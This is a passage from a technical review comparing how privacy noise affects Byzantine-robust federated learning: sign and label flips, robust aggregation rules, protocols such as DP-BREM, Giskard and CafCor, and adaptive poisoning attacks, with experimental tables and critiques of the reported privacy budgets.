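| 2 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

When there is little noise, the corrupted values sit at one end of the ranking and have little effect on the median. Heavy noise determines the ranking itself, so the median shifts as much as the average and is also about 25% noisier. If corrupted workers flip their gradients, the median loses its advantage once the noise is a little over half of the honest value. If they also double the flipped gradients, this happens at a little over twice the honest value. In a large network, the noise in a single message is often many times the honest value in a typical coordinate, so a coordinate-wise rule can help only if momentum or large batches first reduce the noise.

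In *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning*, Ye, Zhu and Ling (2023) analyzed networks without a server and found that privacy noise similarly increases the error that comes from defending against corrupted workers.

Nayak also varied the corrupted share a from 0% to 35%. When fewer than about 20% of the workers were corrupted, both the average and the trimmed mean stayed close to their clean accuracy. The average's accuracy then fell steeply, to 32% at 35% corruption. This fits the earlier formula for enlarged flips. With doubled flips, the average keeps 1 − 3a of the signal, which is 0.4 at 20% corruption and −0.05 at 35%, where the model trains in the wrong direction. The trimmed mean declined more gradually and broke down near 30% corruption, the share it trims at each end. Nayak recommends trimming more than the largest corrupted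 share one expects.

### Label flips that did little

*Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* compares label flips with Gaussian noise that corrupted workers add to their updates. The paper trained a convolutional network on MNIST with four aggregation rules. Its differentially private version uses the sparse vector technique, which releases only values that pass a noisy threshold. The paper does not state the number of workers, the corrupted share or ε. Accuracy after ten rounds was:

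| Rule | No privacy, clean | No privacy, label flips | No privacy, noisy updates | Private, clean | Private, label flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.6% | 98.3% | 63.4% | 50.1% | 46.2% |
| Median | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Krum | 97.7% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 35.7% | 35.6% |

Without privacy, label flips lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points under any rule. Noisy updates lowered it by 35 points with the plain average but hardly at all with the other three rules. The paper's own method hides the updates by mixing them with random values in coded shares. It gave similar results with the median. The paper measures this method's privacy in bits of leaked information, so there is no ε to compare.

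With differential privacy, the plain average was the best of the four rules by at least ten points, with or without label flips. The failure to learn described earlier occurred only with the median, which stayed near the 10% expected from guessing. A likely reason is that the sparse vector technique leaves most coordinates of an update at zero. If fewer than half of the workers report any given coordinate, the median update is zero and the model does not change.

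After ten rounds, label flips had lowered the private average's accuracy by 3.9 points. But its accuracy was already falling by then, even with clean data, and its best accuracy was only 2.0 points lower with flips than without (59.0% against 61.0%), so this is weak evidence that privacy noise makes label flips more harmful. For noisy updates, the private version's results in the paper's table are identical to its clean results, so they can't be used to judge the effect of that corruption under privacy.

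The small effect of label flips agrees with an experiment without privacy by Allen-Zhu and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, their defence reached 69.4% accuracy when labels were flipped by rule, above the 68.0% they call ideal. It had also exceeded the ideal accuracy on CIFAR-10. Most earlier defences performed significantly worse. One of them, Zeno, failed to separate the flipped workers from the honest ones and in effect trained on 6 of the 10 workers at random, and in such cases the defence lowers accuracy more than the flips do.

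### Sign flips against label flips at equal ε

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) comes closest to a controlled comparison, because it tests flipped gradients and flipped labels with the same data, workers, aggregation rules and privacy budget (ε = 13.7, δ = 10⁻⁴). The noise is scaled for a trusted server, so the aggregated messages contain less noise than they would with full worker-side noise. Corrupted workers made up 5 of 15 on MNIST and 3 of 13 on Fashion-MNIST. The honest workers' data were uneven, more so on Fashion-MNIST.

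The paper's own rule, CAF, repeatedly finds the direction in which the messages vary most and lowers the weight of those that deviate along it. It then returns the weighted average with the smallest such variation. With CAF, accuracy was about 90% under label flips, almost the same as without corruption, and close to 80% under sign flips.

At this ε, whether label flips or sign flips do more damage depends on the aggregation rule. The trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median did especially badly under label flips, where the best of them barely passed 50% accuracy. Multi-Krum matched CAF under label flips on Fashion-MNIST but did much worse under sign flips.

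Message length may explain part of this. In the logistic-regression example, a flipped label produced a much longer gradient than a correct label did once the model was mostly right. Several long messages that all push towards the same mistake create a large variance in one direction, which CAF detects. A coordinate-wise rule processes each of the 431,080 parameters separately, and a long message may not stand out in any of them. A plain sign flip is no longer than an honest message, so it gives CAF less to detect.

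The other experiments cannot settle the order, because their designs differ in too many ways:

| Experiment | Data | Corrupted workers | ε for the run | Rule | Accuracy without corruption | Accuracy with corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byz-Clip21-SGD2M, sign flip × 10 | MNIST | added to 20 honest | 3 to 23 | neighbour mixing, median | graphs only | graphs only |
| Byz-Clip21-SGD2M, label flip | MNIST | varied, of 25 | 3 to 23 | neighbour mixing, median | graphs only | graphs only |
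| Allouah and colleagues, both flips | phishing websites | 3 of 7 | 0.19 to 1.14 | SMEA | graphs only | about 75% to 80% |
| Nayak, sign flip × 2 | artificial | 5 of 20 | 9.3 stated, over 900 recalculated | trimmed mean | not tested with noise | 65.1% |
| Coded-computing paper, label flip | MNIST | not stated | not stated | average | 50.1% | 46.2% |
| *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, label flip | MNIST | 5 of 15 | 13.7 | CAF | about 90% | about 90% |
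| The same, sign flip | MNIST | 5 of 15 | 13.7 | CAF | about 90% | close to 80% |

Even the sign-flip attacks vary, with gradients flipped at three different strengths. A robust rule removes a gradient that is flipped and multiplied by ten more easily than one that is only flipped. Tests with the same ε can also have very different amounts of noise, as the two label-flip tests of Byz-Clip21-SGD2M show. Nayak's ε measures privacy for all of a worker's data, while the other stated values measure it for single records.

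These experiments also do not establish a value of ε at which a robust rule stops beating the plain average. Only Nayak varied the noise with both rules under attack, and the privacy accounting there is unreliable. In the coded-computing paper, the average outperformed every robust rule, but ε is unknown. The ratio of noise to signal in the vectors that the rule compares would be a better measure than ε, but none of the papers reports it.

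None of these experiments corrupts features. The coded-computing paper adds noise to the updates after training, which is closer to Wang and colleagues' noisy gradients than to their noisy images. A worker with noisy images would still compute real gradients, and these experiments don't test how those gradients interact with worker-side noise and a robust aggregation rule.

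## Experiments with protocols that change where or how noise is added

When workers add the noise themselves, every honest message becomes long and erratic, which hides corruption. Methods such as Byz-Clip21-SGD2M have to combine messages from many rounds to reduce this effect. Other protocols change where or how the noise is added. Some add it only after the aggregation rule has limited the influence of corrupted messages, one makes most of it cancel, one checks messages against the noise's known distribution, and some reduce every message to signs. Each adds a requirement, such as a trusted server, a large honest majority, much more communication or a few clean records.

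### Adding noise after clipping

In DP-BREM, which appeared at USENIX Security 2025, a trusted server adds the noise at the end of each round:

1. Each worker clips the gradient of every record in its batch to length R, averages the results and updates its momentum.
2. The worker sends its momentum without noise.
3. The server subtracts the previous round's result from each momentum and clips the difference to length C.
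4. The server averages the clipped differences, adds Gaussian noise and adds the total to the previous result. This gives the new result, which determines the model's next step.

This is centred clipping with the previous result as the reference point, which uses no extra privacy budget because that result is already private. The noise can be small because it only has to hide single records. In the MNIST test, each batch had about 30 records, so one record could change a worker's momentum by at most R/30.

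*DP-BREM* compares this method with DP-LFH, which uses the same momentum and clipping but has every worker add noise to its own gradient. With f corrupted workers and d parameters, the bounds on the remaining gradient grow with

- DP-LFH: (ρ + √d · σ) · √(1 + f)
- DP-BREM: ρ · √(1 + f + √d · σ)

where ρ measures the variation between honest gradients and σ sets the noise. For example, if ρ = 1, √d · σ = 10 and f = 20, the two expressions are about 50 and 5.6. Without noise, both would be 4.6. Worker-side noise multiplies the effect of corruption in these bounds, while noise after clipping only adds to it.

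In one of the attacks tested, corrupted workers estimate the average honest gradient from their own data and send its reverse. The next table gives DP-BREM's accuracy under this attack at a stated ε of 4. The dataset is FEMNIST, which contains handwritten letters and digits from 400 writers, and each worker holds one writer's data.

| Clipping threshold C | No corruption | 10% corrupted | 20% corrupted |
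|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 40.7% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 64.7% | 52.4% | 30.5% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 55.5% | 43.6% |
| 3 | 62.1% | 52.8% | 41.3% |
| 4 | 62.7% | 51.4% | 39.2% |

Even at the best threshold, 20% corruption lowered accuracy by 19 points. The tightest threshold was by far the worst, although tight clipping had helped against enlarged messages in the earlier examples. This is probably because most of an honest worker's difference from the common result reflects one person's handwriting. These differences largely cancel in the average, and tight clipping also shrinks the part that honest workers share. The corrupted workers' messages all point in the same direction, so they add up in full even after clipping.

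The label-flip test used a stronger attack than ordinary mislabelling. Each corrupted worker computed gradients with flipped and correct labels, then sent the flipped-label gradient minus the correct one. In the earlier logistic-regression example, this difference is p · x − (p − 1) · x = x, so its length doesn't depend on how well the model has learned the record. The attack also includes a sign flip, because the worker subtracts the honest gradient.

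As the share of corrupted workers rose, DP-BREM lost the least accuracy of the six methods compared, while DP-LFH's accuracy fell sharply. The coordinate-wise median with server-side noise was inaccurate even without corruption, because it needs so much noise. On FEMNIST at ε = 2 with 15% of workers corrupted, however, simply clipping and averaging the workers' gradients was more accurate than DP-BREM.

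The stated privacy budgets are probably too low. The paper converts noise into ε with an approximation containing e^(1/(2σ²)), where σ is the noise relative to the effect of one record, but the standard version contains e^(1/σ²). For the MNIST test with a stated ε of 3, the standard version gives about 4.6. The proof also treats each round's sample of records as fresh, although momentum carries records over from earlier rounds.

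#### Removing the trusted server

DP-BREM+ performs the same calculation without showing the server any worker's momentum. It uses secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined. Each worker clips its own difference and distributes the pieces among the other workers, who verify that the difference has length at most C without learning its value. The workers then jointly generate the noise from random bits that each contributes, so nobody knows or controls it. The server reconstructs only the noisy total.

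This works with tolerable overhead because the rule is a clipped sum. The workers check only one length per message, whereas a median would require many comparisons between hidden numbers. The protocol assumes that corrupted workers are a minority. Each worker's communication grows with the number of workers, the number of corrupted ones and the size of the model, so the protocol suits a group of hospitals better than a million phones. The paper's accuracy tests omit the cryptography because DP-BREM+ computes the same result as DP-BREM.

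### A median found by counting

Giskard also adds noise after a robust rule, but it has no server at all and computes a coordinate-wise median. It avoids sorting hidden numbers by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. For each coordinate:

1. The protocol announces a guess p for the median.
2. Each worker answers 1 if its own value is at most p and 0 otherwise. It splits the answer into secret shares for a small, randomly chosen committee of workers.
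3. The committee checks that every answer is 0 or 1, replaces any other answer with 0, and passes its hidden total up a tree of committees.
4. The top committee adds jointly generated noise and reveals the noisy count. If more than half of the workers answered 1, the next guess is lower, and otherwise it is higher.

In the earlier example with the values 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and −4.0, suppose the search starts between −8 and 8. The first guess is 0, and only one value is at most 0, so the median must be higher. The next guesses are 4, 2 and 1. At least three of the five values are at most each of these, so the median lies between 0 and 1. Three more guesses narrow the interval to 0.875–1, which contains the true median of 0.9.

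A corrupted worker can change each count by only one, no matter how much it enlarges its gradient. If 24% of workers are corrupted and there is no noise, the search still ends between about the 34th and 66th percentiles of the honest values.

#### Accuracy under sign flips

*Giskard* compares its protocol with worker-side noise followed by either the median or CAF, using EMNIST and 11,850 workers, 24% of them corrupted. Under sign flips, Giskard's accuracy stayed near 91% at every privacy budget. The paper reports a lead over both alternatives of about 56% at ε = 10 and 3% at ε = 100. These are almost certainly percentage points, because elsewhere the paper calls the difference between 15% and 33% accuracy 18.9%. On that reading, the alternatives would have reached about 35% at ε = 10 and 88% at ε = 100.

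Giskard was the most accurate method in 11 of the 12 combinations of attack and budget. Its accuracy was much lower under Fall of Empires, an attack in which all corrupted workers send the same multiple of the reversed honest average. At ε = 100, Giskard reached 63.1%, compared with 16.0% for worker-side noise with CAF and 10% for worker-side noise with the median. The identical messages in this attack push every count in the same direction, whereas plain sign flips vary from worker to worker, so some of the corrupted votes cancel. The paper's discussion of these tests doesn't include accuracy figures for label flips.

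The tests imitated the protocol's noise without running the secure computation, and the paper's own formulas raise doubts about whether the full protocol could match them. For T rounds, d parameters and s guesses per median, each count needs noise with a standard deviation of

√(T · d · s / (2r))

where r is a measure of privacy loss that equals about 1.55 at ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Logistic regression on images of 28 by 28 pixels with ten classes has 7,850 parameters. Training it for 100 rounds with ten guesses per median requires noise of about 1,600 in every count, or 13% of the 11,850 workers. For a network with 431,080 parameters, the noise would be about 11,800, as large as the whole population, and the search would be close to guesswork. An accuracy of 91% at ε = 10 therefore implies a small model, a short run or accounting that does not charge for every coordinate.

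The guarantee against corruption covers even fewer rounds, because the proof treats noise in the vote count as additional corrupted votes. With 24% of the workers already corrupted, the guarantee would cover only about ten rounds of the logistic regression at ε = 10.

#### What the secure computation costs

Giskard's main achievement is that the workload rises slowly as more workers join. With 10% corruption, the busiest worker sends and receives 392 GB if there are 1,000 workers and 1.99 TB if there are a million. These figures cover only one median of one coordinate, with ten guesses. At 1 gigabit per second, transferring 392 GB takes 52 minutes. Communication grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so one round of the logistic regression would take about 285 days.

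Committees must also be much larger as the corrupted share of workers approaches a quarter, the most that Giskard tolerates. This is because committees are chosen at random, and fewer than a quarter of each one may be corrupted. The paper allows a failure probability of about one in a trillion. To stay within that probability with 24% of 11,850 workers corrupted, a committee would need about 10,500 members, by a normal approximation. The EMNIST test therefore measures how well the noisy median works at a corruption ratio too high for the tree of small committees.

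Restricting the rule to one that is easy to compute securely also reduces accuracy. In a test without privacy noise, 25 of 100 workers ran the Fall of Empires attack on MNIST. Giskard's median reached 96% accuracy and CAF 99% when the digits were moderately uneven across workers, but the median fell to 18% and CAF only to 97% when they were very uneven. CAF has to find the direction of greatest variation repeatedly, which would take too much computation with hidden messages.

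### Noise that cancels between workers

CafCor, the method in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, lets the server see every message, but most of the noise cancels in their average. Before training, each pair of workers agrees on a secret random seed. In every round, both workers generate the same noise from the seed, and one adds it while the other subtracts it.

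Suppose workers A, B and C have gradients of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. A and B share the noise 7, A and C share −4, and B and C share 2. The worker earlier in the alphabet adds:

- A sends 0.8 + 7 − 4 = 3.8.
- B sends 1.0 − 7 + 2 = −4.0.
- C sends 1.2 + 4 − 2 = 3.2.

Each message reveals little about its sender's gradient, but the average is still exactly 1.0. An exact average could reveal private data, so each worker also adds a little independent noise. This is unnecessary if at least one corrupted worker withholds its seeds from the server, because the noise it shares with the honest workers stays hidden.

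This method is hard to combine with robust aggregation. In the same example, the median of the three messages is 3.2, far from any of the gradients. Noise cancels only when both members of a pair get equal weight, and a robust rule may discard one of them. A corrupted worker can also leave out its half of the noise.

Ten corrupted workers out of 100 have a moderate effect on the noise if the server averages the honest messages. If the noise in each message has a standard deviation of 1 per coordinate and is independent across workers, the average of the 90 honest messages has noise of 0.105. With CafCor, the noise that honest workers share with each other cancels, but the noise they share with corrupted workers leaves 0.035. If every worker were honest, only 0.01 would remain.

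In CafCor, the workers therefore send their momentum to the server, which combines it using CAF, a rule less affected by large noise than a coordinate-wise rule is. The following table compares the privacy terms in the guarantees for worker-level privacy with n = 100 and f = 10. Values are relative to the error with a trusted server and no corruption, which is set to 1, and ignore constants and logarithms.

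| Noise and aggregation | Order of the error | Relative size |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted server, no corruption | d/(n²ε²) | 1 |
| CafCor | (f + 1) · d/(n²ε²) | 11 |
| Independent worker-side noise, no corruption | d/(nε²) | 100 |
| CafCor with the trimmed mean in place of CAF | f · d/(nε²) | 1,000 |

CafCor's advantage over independent noise is a factor of about n/(f + 1), where n is the number of workers and f is the number of corrupted workers. This factor grows with n only if f grows proportionally more slowly. At a fixed corruption ratio of 10%, it stays near ten.

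The computation is manageable. With 30 workers and 2.5 million parameters, CAF took 28 times as long as plain averaging, while SMEA took about 30,000 times as long. Every pair of workers must exchange seeds, but only once, which means 4,950 exchanges for 100 workers. Workers need not trust the server with raw gradients, but the server must follow the procedure. Workers must also stay connected, because one that drops out during a round leaves its partners' noise uncancelled.

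In the main experiment, 100 workers trained for 30 rounds with worker-level privacy. With 5 of them running the Little is Enough attack, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST, matching plain averaging with a trusted server and no corruption. When the corrupted workers also gave their seeds to the server, accuracy on MNIST fell by 8 points. With 10 corrupted workers, accuracy fell further, but CafCor was still far more accurate than independent worker-side noise, which rarely exceeded 30% even without an attack.

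The paper shows its results for sign flips and label flips only in graphs and describes the trends as similar. Its sign-flip and label-flip comparison at ε = 13.7, described in the previous section, does not test the cancellation because it used noise scaled for a trusted server. The experiments that do test it had very weak privacy, with ε = 26.4 or 27.8 on MNIST and 39.6 on Fashion-MNIST. Even at ε = 26.4, e^ε is about 300 billion.

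### Using the noise to recognise false messages

Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning*, keep independent worker-side noise and exploit it. (They are not the Xiang and colleagues who proved the 2026 bounds for worker-level privacy.) The 2023 paper uses small batches, whereas earlier work used large ones to make the noise small compared with the gradient. With small batches the noise dominates, so every honest message looks like a sample from a distribution the server knows.

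When the noise is much larger than the gradient, the server can predict an honest message's length and the distribution of its coordinates. If a model has 25,000 parameters and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each, the noise almost always has a length between 156 and 160. An honest gradient of length 1 changes this length by about 0.003. A worker that flips and doubles its whole noisy message sends one of length about 316, which the server can reject. The server can also reject a message of ordinary length if its coordinates do not follow a bell curve.

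A plain sign flip passes such a test, because reversed Gaussian noise is still Gaussian noise. A worker with flipped labels or corrupted features also passes if it adds its noise as instructed. To catch these workers, the server needs information beyond the messages they send. Xiang and colleagues assume that the server holds two labelled records per class (20 for MNIST) and keeps them secret from the attackers.

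With these records, the server can compute its own rough gradient and check which workers tend to agree with it. One noisy message is weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates over many rounds. For example, suppose the noise along the server's gradient has a standard deviation of 1 and an honest gradient contributes 0.3 in that direction. After 400 rounds, an honest worker's total is about 120 and a sign-flipping worker's is about −120, each with a standard deviation of 20. Xiang and colleagues also normalise every record's gradient to the same length instead of clipping it. Otherwise, the evidence would weaken as gradients shrank during training. With normalisation, there is also no clipping threshold to tune.

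#### How a corrupted majority becomes tolerable

Xiang and colleagues report that their protocol works well with up to 90% of the workers corrupted. The rule that Byzantine workers must be a minority applies when the server has only the workers' messages. If 90 of 100 workers train on labels flipped by a fixed rule and 10 train on correct ones, such a server can't tell which group has the correct labels. A server that also has a few correctly labelled records can tell, even if those records are too few to train a good model.

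The server also has to know a lower limit on the number of honest workers to decide how many of the best-scoring workers it can safely keep. If it keeps only 10 of 100 workers, the noise in the average is √10 (about 3.2) times as large as with all 100, so even perfect detection would not restore the accuracy of a fully honest system.

The labelled records must resemble the workers' data. Xiang and colleagues assume that both are the same kind of data, and ran tests with the same mix of classes and with a different one. A hospital with unusual patients could still legitimately send a gradient that differs from the server's. The paper's list of existing attacks includes label flips by the usual fixed rule and messages of pure noise, but not plain sign flips.

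### Sending only signs

Restricting messages to signs also limits corrupted workers. In DP-RSA, Zhu and Ling's (2022) private version of the method by Li and colleagues, each worker compares its own model with the shared one and sends only the sign of the difference in each coordinate, so a corrupted worker cannot enlarge its message.

Zhu and Ling's "sign-flipping mechanism" is a privacy step, not an attack. Honest workers hide their true signs by flipping each one independently at random, with probability below one half. Because each sign is still more likely to be true than flipped, a majority vote among many workers usually recovers the true sign. A sign-flip attack deliberately reverses the whole message, so its errors do not average out.

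The two kinds of flip do interact. To protect a single sign with budget ε, a worker has to reverse it with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). This reduces the average value of an honest vote to

(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

while a corrupted worker that skips the step still casts a full vote. If all honest workers agree on the true sign, the corrupted workers cancel them out at the following shares:

| ε for one sign | Chance of reversing it | Value of an honest vote | Corrupted share that ties the vote |
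|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 0.76 | 43% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.46 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.24 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 0.05 | 5% |

Randomisation also weakens the votes of workers that only have bad data or that flip their signs before randomising them, so an honest majority still wins on average. The privacy budgets in the table cover just one coordinate in one round. *DP-BREM* criticises Zhu and Ling for counting the privacy loss of a single round, which understates the loss over a complete run.

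In the same paper's experiments, DP-RSA was less accurate than the other methods even when no workers were corrupted. On FEMNIST, it failed to converge even without noise or corruption, possibly because taking signs discards the size of every coordinate. These results come from a competitor's implementation, which added Gaussian noise to the gradient before taking signs, so they do not test the random reversal directly. Xiang and colleagues also describe Zhu and Ling's method as resistant only when privacy is weak and few workers are corrupted.

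*TernaryVote* (2024) lets workers send 0 as well as −1 or 1. Each worker picks a value at random, with probabilities that depend on its gradient, and the server takes a majority vote. The proof covers any share of corrupted workers below one half, but only for "blind" attackers, which are weaker than Byzantine workers.

### Trust, corruption and accuracy compared

The accuracies below come from different datasets, attacks and units of privacy, so they can't be used to rank the protocols. *Giskard* and *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* protect whole workers, while *DP-BREM* and Xiang and colleagues protect single records.

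| Protocol | Trust and other requirements | Corrupted share tolerated | Accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-BREM | Server sees each worker's momentum | Below 50% | 43.6% on FEMNIST with 20% sending the reversed average, stated ε = 4 |
| DP-BREM+ | No trusted server; secure computation among workers | Below 50% | Same as DP-BREM by design |
| Giskard | No server; very heavy communication | Below 25% | About 91% on EMNIST with 24% sign flips, stated ε = 10 to 100 |
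| CafCor | Server follows the procedure; every pair of workers shares a secret | Below 50%, with less benefit as the share grows | 83% on MNIST with 5% using Little is Enough, ε = 27.8 |
| Xiang and colleagues | Server follows the procedure, holds a few secret labelled records and knows the minimum number of honest workers | Up to 90% in experiments | Described as high |
| DP-RSA | No trusted server | Below 50% without noise, less with it | Poor even without corruption in *DP-BREM*'s tests |

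## Tests with attackers who adapt to the privacy mechanism

Most of the tests so far used fixed corruptions, such as flipped gradients or labels, that don't depend on the noise level or aggregation rule. An adaptive attacker chooses its messages based on both, and it can still use a plain flip if nothing else works better. Results for fixed corruptions therefore give only a lower bound on the damage an adaptive attacker can do.

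Privacy noise lets an adaptive attacker do more harm while sending messages that look ordinary. Suppose that in one coordinate every honest worker's value is 1 before it adds noise of standard deviation s, and that 20% of the workers are corrupted. If the corrupted workers flip their values, the average falls to 0.6, whatever s is. If they each send 1 − s instead, their messages look ordinary, because about 16% of honest messages are lower, and the average falls to 1 − 0.2s. At s = 0.1 the average is 0.98, so this hidden attack does much less harm than flipping. The two attacks do equal harm at s = 2, and at s = 5 the hidden attack reduces the average to 0.

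In *Giskard*, at ε = 100 and the same corruption ratio, worker-side noise with CAF came within about 3 points of the paper's own protocol under sign flips but fell 47 points behind it under Fall of Empires. Testing only sign flips would have made the two look almost equally good. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026), a benchmark without privacy noise, also tests sign and label flips alongside attacks that stay within the spread of honest updates and one tailored to the median.

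### Three private training schemes

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, designed attacks specifically for worker-side noise. They tested three schemes:

- **LDPSGD** is the worker-side version of DP-SGD that Naseri and colleagues used.
- **PrivateFL** adds to LDPSGD a preprocessing layer that each worker trains and keeps to itself, which makes the workers' data more alike.
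- **LDP-FL** replaces every parameter of a worker's model with one of two permitted values, chosen at random so that the report is correct on average.

The tests split the data almost evenly across 20 workers. For the first two schemes, ε was 13 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 85 on CIFAR-10, which is very weak privacy. For LDP-FL, ε was between 0.75 and 2.5. By the scheme's formula, these values cover only a single parameter in a single report, while the others cover the whole run, so the lower numbers do not necessarily mean stricter privacy.

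The attacks differ in their goals and in what the corrupted workers know:

| Attack | Goal | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Random messages | Disrupt training | None |
| Reversed training | Raise the model's loss | The worker's own data |
| Steering | Move the average to a chosen bad model | Also the numbers of honest and corrupted workers |
| Adaptive | Raise the loss with messages the aggregation rule will accept | Also the rule and the honest workers' noisy messages |

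Reversed training and steering each have two versions, one that follows the privacy procedure and one that skips it. Reversed training that follows the procedure is the closest to a plain sign flip, and is identical to it for a single training step, because the worker negates its gradients before clipping them and adding noise. Wang, Tong and colleagues did not test ordinary label flips.

### Two corrupted workers and a plain average

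The first test used no robust rule and corrupted 2 of the 20 workers. The table gives error rates, so higher numbers mean more damage. The CIFAR-10 results are for ResNet-18.

| Scheme and data | No attack | Random messages | Reversed, with procedure | Reversed, without | Steering, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDPSGD, MNIST | 5.2% | 30.9% | 84.7% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| LDPSGD, Fashion-MNIST | 22.4% | 40.0% | 55.9% | 55.4% | 90.0% |
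| LDPSGD, CIFAR-10 | 36.8% | 54.0% | 60.6% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| PrivateFL, MNIST | 5.1% | 27.4% | 86.1% | 89.9% | 90.2% |
| PrivateFL, Fashion-MNIST | 22.2% | 39.6% | 48.9% | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| PrivateFL, CIFAR-10 | 37.0% | 54.8% | 59.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| LDP-FL, MNIST | 11.3% | 56.3% | 64.1% | 88.3% | 87.2% |
| LDP-FL, Fashion-MNIST | 18.9% | 55.3% | 48.3% | 87.0% | 87.9% |
| LDP-FL, CIFAR-10 | 21.7% | 31.6% | 53.5% | 51.9% | 84.8% |

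With ten classes, an error of about 90% is no better than guessing. Steering without the privacy procedure came close to that everywhere.

Reversed training with the procedure raises the error on MNIST from 5% to 85%, which is surprisingly large. If two of the 20 workers only flipped signs, 0.8 of the signal would remain, and the error should not rise that much. The attack probably does more damage because it lets corrupted workers take more training steps than honest ones. Each step is clipped but the total change is not, so a corrupted worker's message can be much longer than an honest worker's.

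In LDP-FL a worker cannot enlarge its message, because the server accepts only two values for each parameter. The mechanism itself makes these values extreme. If a layer's true parameters lie within r of a centre c, the permitted values are

c ± r · (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1)

The two values a worker can report lie 2.8r from the centre at ε = 0.75, but only 1.2r from it at ε = 2.5. An honest worker picks between them at random, so its reports are right on average, while a corrupted worker can always pick the harmful one. At ε = 0.75, two corrupted workers out of 20 can shift the average by about 0.28r in every parameter. The honest workers' random choices move the average by up to about 0.6r, but in no consistent direction.

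### Attacks fitted to Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean

Wang, Tong and colleagues tried two defences, Multi-Krum, set to keep 10 of the 20 messages, and the trimmed mean, set to drop the five highest and five lowest values. They did not apply the trimmed mean to LDP-FL, where every value is one of two extremes. They also ruled out judging each worker's model by its accuracy, because the noise can make a single report useless as a model.

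Without adaptation, the attacks became much weaker. On Fashion-MNIST with 3 of 20 workers corrupted, the error rates were:

| Scheme and rule | No attack | Reversed, with procedure | Reversed, without | Steering, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDPSGD, Multi-Krum | 22.4% | 30.6% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| LDPSGD, trimmed mean | 22.2% | 32.1% | 30.8% | 34.7% |
| PrivateFL, Multi-Krum | 22.2% | 23.4% | 22.3% | 22.1% |
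| PrivateFL, trimmed mean | 22.3% | 30.4% | 55.5% | 55.6% |
| LDP-FL, Multi-Krum | 18.7% | 19.0% | 18.6% | 18.9% |

With Multi-Krum, LDPSGD lost accuracy only when the attackers followed the privacy procedure. In most of the earlier tests with plain averaging, attackers who skipped the procedure did at least as much harm, but here skipping it apparently made their messages easy for Multi-Krum to exclude.

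The adaptive attack did much more damage at the same corruption ratio. With three corrupted workers, it raised the error on Fashion-MNIST above 50% under the trimmed mean, compared with 30% to 32% for reversed training with the procedure. On MNIST, the error reached up to 90%. Under Multi-Krum, the error for LDPSGD and PrivateFL exceeded 60% with three corrupted workers and approached 80% with four. LDP-FL with Multi-Krum was more resistant on the two simpler datasets, where the attack needed four or five corrupted workers to have a significant effect, compared with one or two on CIFAR-10.

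This attacker has a large advantage because it reads the honest workers' messages before it sends its own. Wang, Tong and colleagues assume that it intercepts them on the way to the server, which encrypted connections would normally prevent. Xiang and colleagues assume in their 2026 theorems for a trusted server that corrupted workers see only what the server has published in earlier rounds. Boudou and colleagues assume access to all communication between the honest workers and the server for their attack, which first infers whether a particular record is present. An attacker that must estimate the spread of the honest workers' messages from its own data should do less damage than one that can measure it.

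The thresholds also depend on how the data are divided among workers. When the data were divided less evenly, two corrupted workers could stop LDPSGD and PrivateFL from converging under Multi-Krum. Under the trimmed mean, three corrupted workers lowered LDPSGD's accuracy by only about 10% when the data were most uneven. Wang, Tong and colleagues suggest that the corrupted workers' own data were then so unbalanced that the rule excluded more of their values. Both rules were strongly robust when the data were almost perfectly even. This is hard to reconcile with the main tests, in which the size of each class already varied by only about 4% from worker to worker. With 20 workers, the thresholds can be measured only in steps of 5%, so the exact values may not apply to larger systems.

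### Stronger privacy and a failure without an attacker

Wang, Tong and colleagues raised the noise multiplier in LDPSGD and PrivateFL from 0.5 to 5, which lowered the privacy budget ε from about 33 to 0.75. At ε = 0.75, corrupting one or two of the 20 workers (5% to 10%) was enough for highly effective attacks on both schemes, even with robust aggregation. At ε = 13, the attack on Multi-Krum needed about three corrupted workers to push the error above 60%.

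Stronger noise can help this attacker by spreading out the honest messages, so the rule accepts more extreme ones, and by weakening the honest signal the attacker has to overcome. Stronger noise also lowers accuracy without any attack, so the effect of corruption at ε = 0.75 is the difference in error rate between the attacked run and an honest run with the same noise.

In LDP-FL, the model stayed stable at ε = 0.674 but failed to converge at ε = 0.673, where the error jumped to about 88.7%. Too much noise caused this failure, so it should not count as damage from the attack. A model that always answers "1" has almost exactly this error on MNIST, and an attacker can hardly make such a model worse.

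Wang, Tong and colleagues call this a critical threshold for using LDP-FL in practice. By the formula above, though, the change from 0.674 to 0.673 makes the permitted values only 0.14% more extreme. Such a small increase can make a run fail if it is already close to failing, but the exact threshold probably depends on the network, the learning rate and the random seed.

### Extreme features in private graph learning

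Manipulated features can also do more harm as ε falls. The evidence comes from graph learning, in which a model uses both people's features and the links between them, for example to classify the users of a social network. In the locally private version, each user adds noise to their own features before sending them to the server. The server averages each user's features with their neighbours' to reduce the noise, then trains a model on the results.

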